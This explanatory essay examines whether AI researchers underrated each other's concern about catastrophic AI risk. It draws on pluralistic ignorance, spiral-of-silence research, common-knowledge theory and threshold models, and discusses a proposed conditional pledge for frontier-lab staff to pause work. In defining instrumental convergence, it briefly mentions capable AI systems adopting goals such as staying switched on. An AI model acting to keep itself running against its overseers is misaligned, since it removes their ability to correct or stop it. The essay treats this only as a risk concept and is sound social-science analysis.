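# Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge of concern among AI researchers

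## The claim and the concepts it uses

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Social psychologists have used the idea since the 1930s to explain why groups keep up customs that few of their members like, and why confused students don't ask questions in class. Many people who follow artificial intelligence now apply it to AI researchers. On their account, much of the field was privately concerned but said little because each researcher thought colleagues were unworried. "Concern" here means the view that advanced AI could plausibly cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

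The account comes with a remedy, which is to make the concern visible. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which prominent scientists and company heads signed in 2023, wrote that they meant it partly to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. (Common knowledge is what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and so on.)

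Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. Researchers were worried.
2. They underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried.
3. This error kept them quiet.
4. A public statement corrects the error, and people then behave differently.

Each link needs its own evidence. A survey that finds widespread concern supports only link 1. Link 3 would be false if researchers were worried, and wrong about one another's views, but kept quiet because they feared their employers. Many people speaking up in the months after a statement would not by itself establish link 4, because an alarming new AI system released in the same months could also have prompted them.

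### Where the idea comes from

The term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in a 1931 book by Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Writers often credit it to Allport's 1924 textbook *Social Psychology*, but Allport wrote there only of an "illusion of universality of opinions", as Dale Miller points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research.

Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University on several topics, including whom their fraternities should admit. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers showed that they wrongly believed they were in the minority.

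A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. The Syracuse students' own views on admission were first-order beliefs, and their guesses about their fraternity brothers' views were second-order. Pluralistic ignorance is an error in second-order beliefs, and Miller adds two conditions that matter for AI researchers. The group has to be confidently wrong about itself, not just unsure. Its members also have to share the error and err in the same direction, so one researcher misreading colleagues is not pluralistic ignorance. Katz and another student of Allport's, Richard Schanck, described the extreme case in 1938: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

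Researchers measure the error by asking respondents for their own view and their guess about the average member's view, then comparing the average answers to the two questions. These averages can differ even when there is a false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself, which appears as a correlation between people's own views and their guesses. Suppose that 60% of a field is worried, that worried researchers guess 30%, and that unworried ones guess 10%. The worried researchers guess higher than the unworried ones, as the false consensus effect predicts, but both groups guess far too low. A worried researcher who remembers knowing that some colleagues agreed is therefore not a counterexample to link 2.

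The strict definition also requires a majority of researchers to be worried. If 30% were worried and everyone guessed 5%, the field would not meet that definition, but it would meet Miller's looser wording, in which group members "systematically misestimate" their peers. The silencing in link 3 could work just as well in that case. People who make the claim about AI tend to say "many" researchers, so the looser reading is fairer to test.

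### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known demonstration comes from Princeton University. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller suspected that students there went along with a heavy-drinking culture they privately disliked. For their 1993 paper, they asked students to rate how comfortable they were with other students' drinking habits, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (very), and then how comfortable they thought the average Princeton student was. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) repeated both questions in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*.

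The students' own comfort averaged 5.3, while their estimates for the average student averaged just above 7, according to the psychologist Erika Weisz's account of the study in Nautilus, *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election* (2020). In a representative sample the two figures should match, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own comfort. The students also overestimated how uniform their peers' opinions were. Over time the men's private attitudes drifted towards the norm they had imagined. In the same way, AI researchers who misjudge what their field believes could come to sincerely hold the view they had wrongly attributed to it.

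A gap of this kind does not show that the error changes anyone's behaviour. Most of the evidence on pluralistic ignorance comes from one-off surveys, and Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* cites a warning from the researchers Sargent and Newman that part of the gap in such surveys may reflect poor estimation, or respondents presenting themselves well. Schroeder and Prentice therefore ran an experiment, which in effect tested links 3 and 4 on a different subject. They assigned 452 first-year students, in their residential groups, to one of two discussions about alcohol. In one, a facilitator described the finding that students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and the group discussed why. In the other, students discussed how to make responsible decisions as individuals. Four to six months later, 143 of the students completed a follow-up questionnaire. Those who had heard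 about the misjudgement reported 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05.

This appears to support link 4, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = .05), and fewer than a third of the original participants took part in the follow-up. In September, the students had rated the average student 0.78 points above themselves on the comfort scale. By the follow-up, that gap had shrunk to 0.25, with a similar reduction in both groups. The students who learned about the error therefore drank less than the others but were no better at estimating their peers' comfort. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had weakened the norm's influence because students felt less pressure to conform once they knew that support for drinking was not unanimous. If the same holds for AI researchers, a signed statement could make them more willing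 to speak without much improving their estimates of how many colleagues are worried.

### How a group comes to misjudge itself

Miller describes two routes to the error, and both are possible in a research field. One arises in large groups, where people know most of their peers only through the visible ones, who may be unrepresentative. At Vassar College around 1970, students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, which the psychologist Charles Korte attributed to a vocal and conspicuous liberal minority. An AI researcher who judged the field by its most quotable members could similarly overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' concern.

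In the other route, people meet face to face, hide their own doubts, and assume that others who look calm have none. Miller and Cathy McFarland demonstrated this in 1987 with participants who did not understand an assignment. Those who admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them from asking for help thought the others had refrained because they were not confused. Company directors may do something similar. Simply Psychology cites work by Westphal and Bednar (2005), who found that directors privately doubted a struggling firm's strategy while assuming that their fellow directors were confident in it. This is probably the classic example closest to an AI company, since directors are also experts with a stake in the enterprise.

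The two routes have different remedies. Meeting more colleagues should correct an impression that came from a loud few, but it will do little good if those colleagues are all hiding their concern, and it may make matters worse. According to the theory of the spiral of silence, the two routes combine when people who feel outnumbered go quiet, which makes their view look even rarer.

### Preference falsification

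People can also hide their views without misjudging what others think. In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", a definition quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. The private preference is what a person would express without social pressure. The definition therefore involves pressure but does not require anyone to be mistaken about others. For example, citizens who hate a dictator but applaud in public are falsifying their preferences even if each knows that the neighbours hate the dictator too.

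Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, make the converse point with the drinking students. A student can overestimate how much others drink, and drink more as a result, without ever having to say that heavy drinking is good. Silence about AI risk falls between these cases. A researcher who says nothing has not claimed to be unworried. The silence is falsification only if colleagues will read it as unconcern and the researcher stays silent for that reason.

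In Kuran's model, as Ross and Wang set it out, a person deciding what to say in public weighs reputational utility (what other people's reactions will bring) against expressive utility (the satisfaction of being sincere). A few people care so much about sincerity that they speak regardless. As others join them, candour does less harm to a speaker's reputation, until for most people it becomes a benefit and the old consensus collapses. Kuran had in mind upheavals such as the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, where people had also failed to realise how many others were pretending. Falsification and pluralistic ignorance often occur together, which is one reason social scientists blur the distinction between them.

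Ross and Wang distinguish falsification from misperception because they expect change to come at different speeds. Norms that rest on falsification tend to change suddenly. Where people misperceive each other, change tends to be gradual, unless a single, highly credible source can get nearly everyone's attention at once. A statement signed by the field's most famous scientists might be such a source, so the speed of any change among AI researchers would be weak evidence about which process was at work.

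### Other reasons for a quiet field

The simplest alternative is that researchers said little because they were not worried. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* offers some support for this. Its team read thousands of researchers' written answers and found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, so it was not among the ten most common. But a person can think extinction is plausible and still worry more about a more immediate problem, so the figure is a poor measure of the concern discussed here.

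Another possibility is that researchers had not made up their minds. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. People can be unfamiliar with an argument and still have a settled view of its conclusion, but the unfamiliarity suggests that some respondents, on both sides, had not thought much about their answers and could change them.

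Worried researchers might also have been right about how much speaking up would hurt them. But if the harm is colleagues' scorn, anyone who underestimates colleagues' worry will probably overestimate the scorn, which is pluralistic ignorance again. This explanation is distinct from pluralistic ignorance when the harm comes from elsewhere, such as an employer, a funder or a few powerful senior researchers who really are dismissive.

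Finally, silence can be strategic. A researcher may expect talking privately to management to achieve more than a public letter, or fear that talk of enormously powerful AI will only attract more money to building it. Unlike in the previous case, the researcher expects speaking out to harm their aims rather than their career.

| If the field was quiet because researchers... | a private survey would find | guesses about colleagues would be | after a public statement |
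|---|---|---|---|
| misjudged one another (pluralistic ignorance) | much concern | too low | guesses rise and worried people speak, even if private views stay put |
| were sincerely unconcerned | little concern | low, and about right | little changes, apart from some open disagreement |
| were undecided | many middling answers that shift with the wording | scattered, with no steady lean | private views move, because people treat the signatures as evidence |
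| judged the cost correctly | much concern, if answers are anonymous | about right | people speak only if the statement makes speaking safer |
| kept quiet for strategic reasons | much concern | about right | people speak only if speaking now looks useful |

A private survey can separate the first row from the two below it, but it cannot separate pluralistic ignorance from justified fear or strategy, because researchers are worried in all three cases. Their behaviour after a public statement helps only a little more. Signatures reveal colleagues' worry but also make it safer to speak, so a researcher who always knew of that worry might speak up only because the risk had fallen. Researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views are therefore the most telling evidence, but surveys of AI researchers seldom collect them.

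Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* notes that the test requires a sample that closely represents the group. If worried researchers are more willing than others to answer a survey about AI risk, the survey will overstate concern, and accurate guesses will look too low. The guesses must also be about the same people as the survey, because staff at one company may know their colleagues' views well but not know what academics think.

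For the same reason, a gap between what insiders know and what the public knows is not pluralistic ignorance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) describes how differently the two groups hear a "p(doom)" of 10%, meaning a one-in-ten estimate that AI will end in catastrophe. Inside a lab, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would accept such odds from a plane or a nuclear reactor. If everyone in the lab already knows that colleagues give figures like that, they are not mistaken about one another's views. A public warning may then shock voters and change policy without researchers learning anything new about one another, so the size of the public reaction is not evidence for link 2.

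## Spiral-of-silence theory and how well it has held up

The spiral of silence, a theory the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974, is the best-known account of why people who misjudge their colleagues' views might keep quiet. Researchers have tested it for half a century, mostly on political opinions, and their results give a rough idea of how much silence a mistaken belief about one's peers can produce.

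### How the spiral works

Noelle-Neumann began from a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, the two main parties stayed level in voters' intentions while expectations about who would win swung sharply. She suspected that one side's supporters had become more visible, and that the public had mistaken visibility for numbers. Her theory generalises this in four steps:

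1. People fear isolation, so they would rather not be caught holding an unpopular view.
2. They keep track of opinion. From conversation and the media, they form a sense of which views are common and which are gaining ground.
3. Those who feel outnumbered, or feel that they are losing ground, say less. Those who feel they are winning say more.
4. This changes what everyone hears. The quieter view now seems rarer than before, more of its holders fall silent, and the process repeats.

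The spiral of silence can start even when everyone judges opinion correctly. In that case, it silences a real minority and makes it look smaller than it is. It can hide a majority only if something first makes that majority look small. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) uses a mathematical model to show one way this could happen. When members of a minority interact slightly more with each other, they get steady encouragement and become loud, while members of the majority learn that speaking up brings more challenge than support. A close-knit group of confident sceptics could have had this effect in AI, though a model can only show that it is possible.

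Noelle-Neumann measured willingness to speak by asking people to imagine a five-hour train journey on which a stranger in their compartment starts talking for or against a controversial position. Respondents then said whether they would like to join the conversation.

The theory makes an exception for a "hard core" of people who have held an unpopular view for so long that they have nothing left to lose by voicing it. The few researchers who warned loudly about AI for years are therefore not evidence against a spiral. But the exception makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can claim after the fact that anyone who spoke while outnumbered belonged to the hard core. Charles Salmon and Gerald Kline, two of the critics cited in McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*, objected in 1985 that the theory neglects how much people care about an issue, which may outweigh any fear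 of isolation.

### The size of the effect

In 1997, Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 surveys covering more than 9,000 people and found an average correlation of about .05 between thinking that others shared one's opinion and being willing to voice it. In 2018, Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies covering about 27,000 people and found a correlation of .10. You would find a correlation of that size if 55% of people who thought their view was popular were willing to speak, compared with 45% of those who thought it was unpopular.

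The effect was much larger, at .34 (roughly 67% against 33%), when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about an issue that touched their own lives. People seem to care most about the opinions of those they will have to face again, and that probably includes colleagues. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* reports a 2013 survey about the US government surveillance that Edward Snowden had revealed. Workers who thought their co-workers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a workplace conversation on the subject.

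Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, analysed 439 responses from 58 American members of political forums on Reddit, on topics such as abortion and military spending. Users said they would be likely to post about half of the opinions they believed most of the forum shared, and 28% of those they believed it did not. Since they would have left half of the popular opinions unposted too, a good deal of silence has nothing to do with feeling outnumbered. The more strongly users agreed with a view, the more likely they were to post it, much as Salmon and Kline would expect. The gap between popular and unpopular opinions was narrower for upvoting, which lets users endorse someone else's comment anonymously. Users said they would be likely to upvote 83% of the opinions they believed were popular and 65% of those they believed were not.

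The feedback in step 4 can magnify differences like these. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers in a field are worried about an AI catastrophe, and all 100 speak up at the rates the Reddit users gave. If the worried researchers believe they are the minority, about 17 of them speak, along with 20 of the 40 who are unworried, so worry sounds like a minority view. If the same 60 believe they are the majority, about 30 of them speak, against 11 of the others, and worry sounds even more common than it is. The worried researchers would see their belief confirmed in both cases, even though private opinions are the same.

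Silence can hide a majority only up to a certain size. Suppose a fraction *p* of people speak when they think they are in the majority, and a smaller fraction *q* speak when they think they are outnumbered. The false belief about which side is larger then sustains itself only if the true majority's share is smaller than *p*/(*p* + *q*).

| Speaking rates based on | Speak if they feel in the majority | Speak if they feel outnumbered | Largest majority that silence could hide |
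|---|---|---|---|
| Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan, average | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, average | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 50% | 28% | about 64% |
| Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, strongest case | 67% | 33% | 67% |

With an average effect, the spiral of silence could hide a majority view only if barely more than half the field held it. With the strongest effect, it could hide a view held by up to two-thirds of the field. These calculations assume that people judge opinion by counting those who speak up and that they hear each speaker equally, which is too simple for a field where a few people have most of the audience.

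Most of the surveys behind these figures collected data at only one point in time, so they can't show whether silence leads to more silence. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, by contrast, uses three rounds of survey data about unemployment and reports that changes in the opinion climate and changes in people's readiness to speak were related as Noelle-Neumann predicted.

### Talking about climate change

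The closest parallel to the claim about AI researchers is climate change, another scientific question on which people may hide their alarm. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, tested whether Pennsylvania State University students were less willing to discuss climate change if they underestimated how concerned other students were.

The first of two studies involved 305 students who did not doubt climate change. Each had already picked, from a set of graphs, the one they thought best represented other undergraduates' opinions. Six weeks later, the students imagined a group project in which the conversation drifts to the weather, and rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who had correctly seen their peers as mostly concerned averaged −0.23, so even they leaned towards saying nothing. Those who thought most of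 their peers doubted climate change averaged −0.85. Students who thought their peers were disengaged or polarised fell in between, but did not differ reliably from the accurate group. Beliefs about peers accounted for about 3% of the variation in willingness to bring up climate change. Beliefs about the American public had no detectable effect.

Whether a student counted as "correct" depended on which categories Geiger and Swim treated as concerned. In the screening questionnaire, only 38% of students put themselves in the two most concerned of six categories. Concerned students were a majority only if the 27% who called themselves "cautious" are included. Surveys of AI researchers raise the same difficulty when many people give middling answers.

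In the second study, an experiment, 194 students in groups used electronic clickers to give their opinions on climate change, then saw a graph that supposedly showed their class's answers. The experimenters had prepared two graphs, one of a mostly concerned class and one of a mostly unconcerned class, and chose between them at random. The students then rated how willing they were to take part in a discussion that was about to begin. They were more willing when the graph matched their own view, and this was as true of doubters as of concerned students. The effect was again small, explaining about 4% of the variation in willingness.

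The experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than a survey can, but everyone in a session saw the same graph, so it had far fewer independent trials than students. It also lacked a control group that saw no graph, so the results can't show whether learning that others agreed made students more willing to talk or learning that others disagreed made them less willing. Only the first effect would help a public statement about AI work.

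Geiger and Swim also told some classes that concern had been rising and others that it had been falling. Noelle-Neumann's theory implies that people speak more readily when their side is gaining ground, but the trend students were told about made no difference to their willingness to speak.

The students' reasons for staying quiet also differed from those the theory predicts. In both studies, students who expected disagreement were less willing to talk partly because they thought they would seem less competent. Expecting to be disliked, which is closer to what Noelle-Neumann meant by isolation, did not explain their reluctance. Geiger and Swim attribute this to climate change being a scientific topic. If they are right, a worried AI researcher would be more afraid of seeming naive than of losing friends, and a reputation for competence matters a great deal in research.

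### Predicted and actual speech

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's predictions about themselves, and people are poor at predicting when they will speak up. Geiger and Swim cite several studies in which people expected to object to a prejudiced remark but stayed quiet when they heard one. An imagined conversation leaves out much of what makes speaking up hard, such as the chance that others will interrupt or remember the remark later.

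It's unclear which way this biases the results. If everyone overrates their courage equally, the measured difference between those who feel outnumbered and those who don't will be roughly accurate. If people who feel outnumbered overrate it most, the true effect is larger than the surveys measure. *The Spiral of Silence and Fear of Isolation* (2007), a study of whether Americans would voice opinions about a possible invasion of Iraq, concluded that the usual measures had probably understated conformity.

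Fewer studies have measured actual speech. The students in the climate experiment went on to hold their discussion, but Geiger and Swim reported only the willingness they had expressed beforehand. In 2003, the psychologist John Bassili found that people take slightly longer to state a minority opinion, which is a subtler sign of inhibition.

Zhao and colleagues also compared what people post on Reddit's main US politics forum with what its members believe. About 74% of the content leaned liberal, while 59% of active members described themselves as liberal. A spiral of silence is one possible explanation for this gap between public and private opinion. Alternatively, liberal members might enjoy posting more, or the news outlets whose articles the forum accepts might lean liberal.

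### Scientists among their peers

Scientists depend on their peers' good opinion more than most people do, because someone who hears an unpopular view at a conference may later review the speaker's papers, sit on a grant panel or decide whom to hire. In *Political diversity in social and personality psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) asked members of a mostly liberal field whether they would use this power against conservatives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Where are the conservative social psychologists?*, respondents said they would be more likely to reject a paper or grant application with a conservative perspective, and would favour a liberal job candidate. The more liberal they were, the more willing they were to discriminate. The article concludes that conservatives in the field "have good reason to stay hidden", so in this case people keep quiet because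 they have judged their colleagues correctly.

Psychology also provides a case that looks more like a mistake. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) asked professors about ten contested conclusions, such as the claim that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. The professors rated how confident they were that each was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting. Those who were more confident in the taboo conclusions reported more self-censorship, so the field's public discussion may make those conclusions look less credible than its members privately find them. Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions for saying what they believed, yet most opposed punishing peers on moral grounds and felt contempt for colleagues who petition for retractions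 on those grounds.

The professors seem to have feared a punishment that most of their colleagues opposed. Clark and colleagues suggest that not knowing one another's views could produce pluralistic ignorance here. But a determined minority can damage a career whatever the majority thinks, so the fear may be reasonable. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 34% of US faculty had come under pressure from peers over controversial work. Only 470 of the 4,603 professors whom Clark and colleagues invited gave any answers, so those who responded may not be typical.

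Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of being fired as untenured ones. Job security evidently does little to make people feel safe, so a tenured AI professor's silence is weak evidence that the professor is unworried.

A psychologist who endorses a taboo conclusion about race or sex risks moral condemnation, whereas an AI researcher who talks about extinction is more likely to meet ridicule. So climate scientists, whose critics have long called them alarmists, are a better comparison. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that such pressure can lead climate scientists to take positions they would otherwise avoid. One mechanism they proposed is that loud contrarians make scientists who disagree with them think they are outnumbered.

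Geiger and Swim cite that paper as having found pluralistic ignorance among climate scientists, but it does not measure what scientists thought their colleagues believed. It is a case study of how scientists came to write about a "pause" in global warming. In *Seepage*, a summary for general readers on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky grants that showing that such mechanisms operate in science is "a different matter" from describing them. Scientists might also have studied the slowdown simply because it was interesting.

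Members of a profession have better information about one another than members of the general public do. AI researchers share offices and go to the same seminars, and anyone who fears looking foolish on stage can first raise the subject privately with a trusted colleague. This should limit their errors about close colleagues, if not about the whole field. Close colleagues may also matter most for whether people speak, if the climate study is a guide, since students responded to what they believed about their fellow students but not about the public. A spiral is therefore most plausible for worried researchers whose immediate colleagues seem dismissive. Some of them may leave for teams that share their concern, much as Reddit users can move to forums where their opinions are common. They could speak freely there, but their former colleagues would hear even fewer worried voices.

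## How a public list of signatures could end a silence

The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk wanted to create common knowledge, which is harder than informing people. If each researcher got a private email, they could all learn exactly how many of them are worried. With a signed letter in a newspaper, each reader would also know what the other readers had learned, and that can determine whether anyone speaks up.

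### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, whatever they think the others know. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though the class learns nothing new about the instructor.

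The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined it in 1976. The game theorist Michael Chwe applied it to public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that people are more likely to support an authority or a rebellion if others do, and that "public rituals, rallies and ceremonies generate the necessary common knowledge" (quoted in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*).

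An announcement can change what people do even if everyone already knew its content. Suppose two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither diner moves, since each thinks the cook may mean the other. But each can then work out that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own at the first ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement. At the second ring, both wipe their faces.

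### Sixty worried researchers

Suppose that 60 of a field's 100 researchers are worried about an AI catastrophe. Each of the 60 will say so in public only if at least 30 others do, but each believes that only 10 colleagues are worried, so all 60 stay silent.

Now suppose a pollster privately emails each of them the true figure. This corrects their mistake about private opinions, but it may change nothing else. A researcher who reads the email learns that enough of her colleagues are worried. But whether they speak depends on what they expect others to do, and as far as she knows, they still believe the number is 10. So she expects them to stay silent and stays silent herself. The other 59 can reason the same way, even though they all now know the true number.

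Publishing the figure where everyone will see it removes this doubt, but silence remains a stable outcome because each researcher knows that anyone who spoke up while the rest stayed silent would be alone. Everyone speaking is also stable, since each of the 60 would have the company of 59 others and no reason to regret it. Common knowledge that many people are worried makes it possible for them to speak, but they must also expect one another to do so. The tipping point is 31 speakers, when each has 30 others for company and the remaining 29 worried researchers can safely join.

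A published poll would show that 60 people are worried, while a list with 31 names would show that 31 have already said so publicly. However, it would be hard to get the first 31 people to sign.

The worried researchers could perhaps find one another without a public event, since in the example 31 of them with common knowledge among themselves would be enough. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020) makes a similar point about revolts. It argues that common belief is too strict a requirement for studying how people in a network coordinate, and proposes a weaker one called factional belief. In practice, though, 31 people who all trust each other enough to talk about this are more likely to be found inside a company's safety team than across a whole field.

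### Cascades

In the example everyone has the same threshold, so nobody goes first. Real people differ, and a few will speak even if they are alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory of collective action on such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. One may care little about the cause but have nothing to lose, while the other cares a great deal but has a job to protect.

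Granovetter's example was a riot, but it works equally well for speaking out. In a group of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, one at each number, the person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but nobody would need only one other speaker, so the cascade would stop after one person.

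In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have spoken by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process stops when *r* no longer changes. The odd spacing of the first example isn't essential to the result. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 speakers out of 100. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the formula gives about 4 speakers in the end. If it is 13, all 100 speak.

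Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, a quiet field of AI researchers may contain nearly as much concern as an outspoken one, and a sudden wave of warnings may follow from a small change in a few people's willingness to speak out early.

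Cascades may be sturdier than this suggests, because people talk to each other as well as watch each other. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000), people tell their contacts how willing they are to take part. This helps later joiners learn about earlier ones, and it creates common knowledge among those who would join at the same stage. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they talk, each can see that the other and the first speaker make two, so they can step forward together. The person with threshold 3 then has three speakers to follow, and the cascade reaches all 100 people. Chwe had argued in a 1996 working paper that "bandwagon" models like Granovetter's overstate how fragile collective action is.

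Chance can also close the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to exact thresholds. For example, someone who usually waits for two others to speak will occasionally speak after one.

### Signing on condition that others sign

Nobody has to go first if signatures are conditional. In the example with 60 worried researchers, an organiser could collect signatures in secret and promise to publish them only if at least 31 people sign. If fewer do, only the organiser knows who signed. If 31 or more do, every signer appears alongside at least 30 others, which is enough for each of them. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

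Signing is then safe even for a researcher who still thinks only 10 colleagues are worried, though she would probably see no point in it. A small inconvenience, or a slight doubt about whether the organiser can keep a secret, might put her off. Publishing a survey first would help by giving her a reason to sign.

If thresholds differ, the organiser can let each signer name a condition and then publish the names of the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. In Granovetter's second crowd, that group is all 100 people, despite the gap in thresholds that stopped the cascade.

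### The pledge to stop work

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 May 2026, proposed a version of this for staff at frontier AI companies. It asked whether researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company made the same promise. The post left both numbers open. It listed the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stopping could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but working only on safety.

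The organisers would first survey employees to see whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. If one did, a secure website would collect real names and check where each person worked. It would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, but publish running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A". Pledgers could then see when the condition was nearly met and make plans. The plan was inspired by biologists who had voluntarily halted work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and the post offered it to anyone willing to run it.

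The proposal's author suspects that worried researchers keep working on AI partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone. This differs from pluralistic ignorance because it could be true even if they all knew how worried their colleagues were.

The post lists serious obstacles. Pledgers could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing a job. The author had "no real solutions" for checking that someone works at a company without the employer finding out, and doubted that any method would be free of risk. The scheme depends on solving this problem, because a conditional signature is safe only if the list stays secret when the pledge fails.

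One commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing resources and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also estimated that the companies they distrusted were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless staff at xAI joined in. The author replied that most people still think the companies need their researchers, but agreed that the chance to have a major impact might be disappearing.

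The condition would also protect pledgers less than it protects people who only sign a letter. It guarantees that no one acts alone, which helps with ridicule or the fear of being singled out, but does much less for someone whose visa depends on the job. And because the pledge requires *N* people from every company, the staff of the least willing company could block it for everyone.

Seeing the running totals rise would encourage people with higher thresholds to sign, as in Granovetter's model. But if the totals stayed low because researchers feared for their visas, onlookers might conclude that few were worried, and the pledge would have deepened the misperception. The post's author thought even a failed pledge would be useful as evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

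### Testing whether publicity matters

The psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested the effect of common knowledge directly. For *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), they ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or make hot dogs or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the partner doing the matching job. The researchers varied what players knew about whether working together would pay:

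- With private knowledge, a player knew that it would pay but not whether the partner knew.
- With shared knowledge, a player also knew that the partner knew. In a deeper version, the player knew that the partner knew this too.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to both.

In an experiment described in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of participants chose to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The gap between the last two figures supports making a public statement rather than sending private emails. But half of the participants took the risk with only shared knowledge, so private emails might move some people too. The participants were also strangers whose interests coincided, with small sums at stake and no employer who might punish their choice.

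People often act without common knowledge, even when doing so hurts them. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 people play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. They do best by meeting in the canteen, but may go there only if they arrive before 9:00, and they lose heavily if they choose different places. At 8:50, a player can't tell whether the colleague arrives at 8:40 or 9:00, so going to the canteen is risky. At 8:40, a player knows that both are early enough, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and face that risk. The same reasoning applies at 8:30 and every earlier time, so the only safe strategy is always to go to the office.

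Hardly anyone played that way. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and many of them were alone there. Fewer than 4% recognised that no arrival time was safe. Players recruited online kept an average of $2.36 of a $10 bonus, although always choosing the office would have guaranteed them $9.80. If researchers behave like these players, a private correction could prompt some to speak before enough others are ready to join them.

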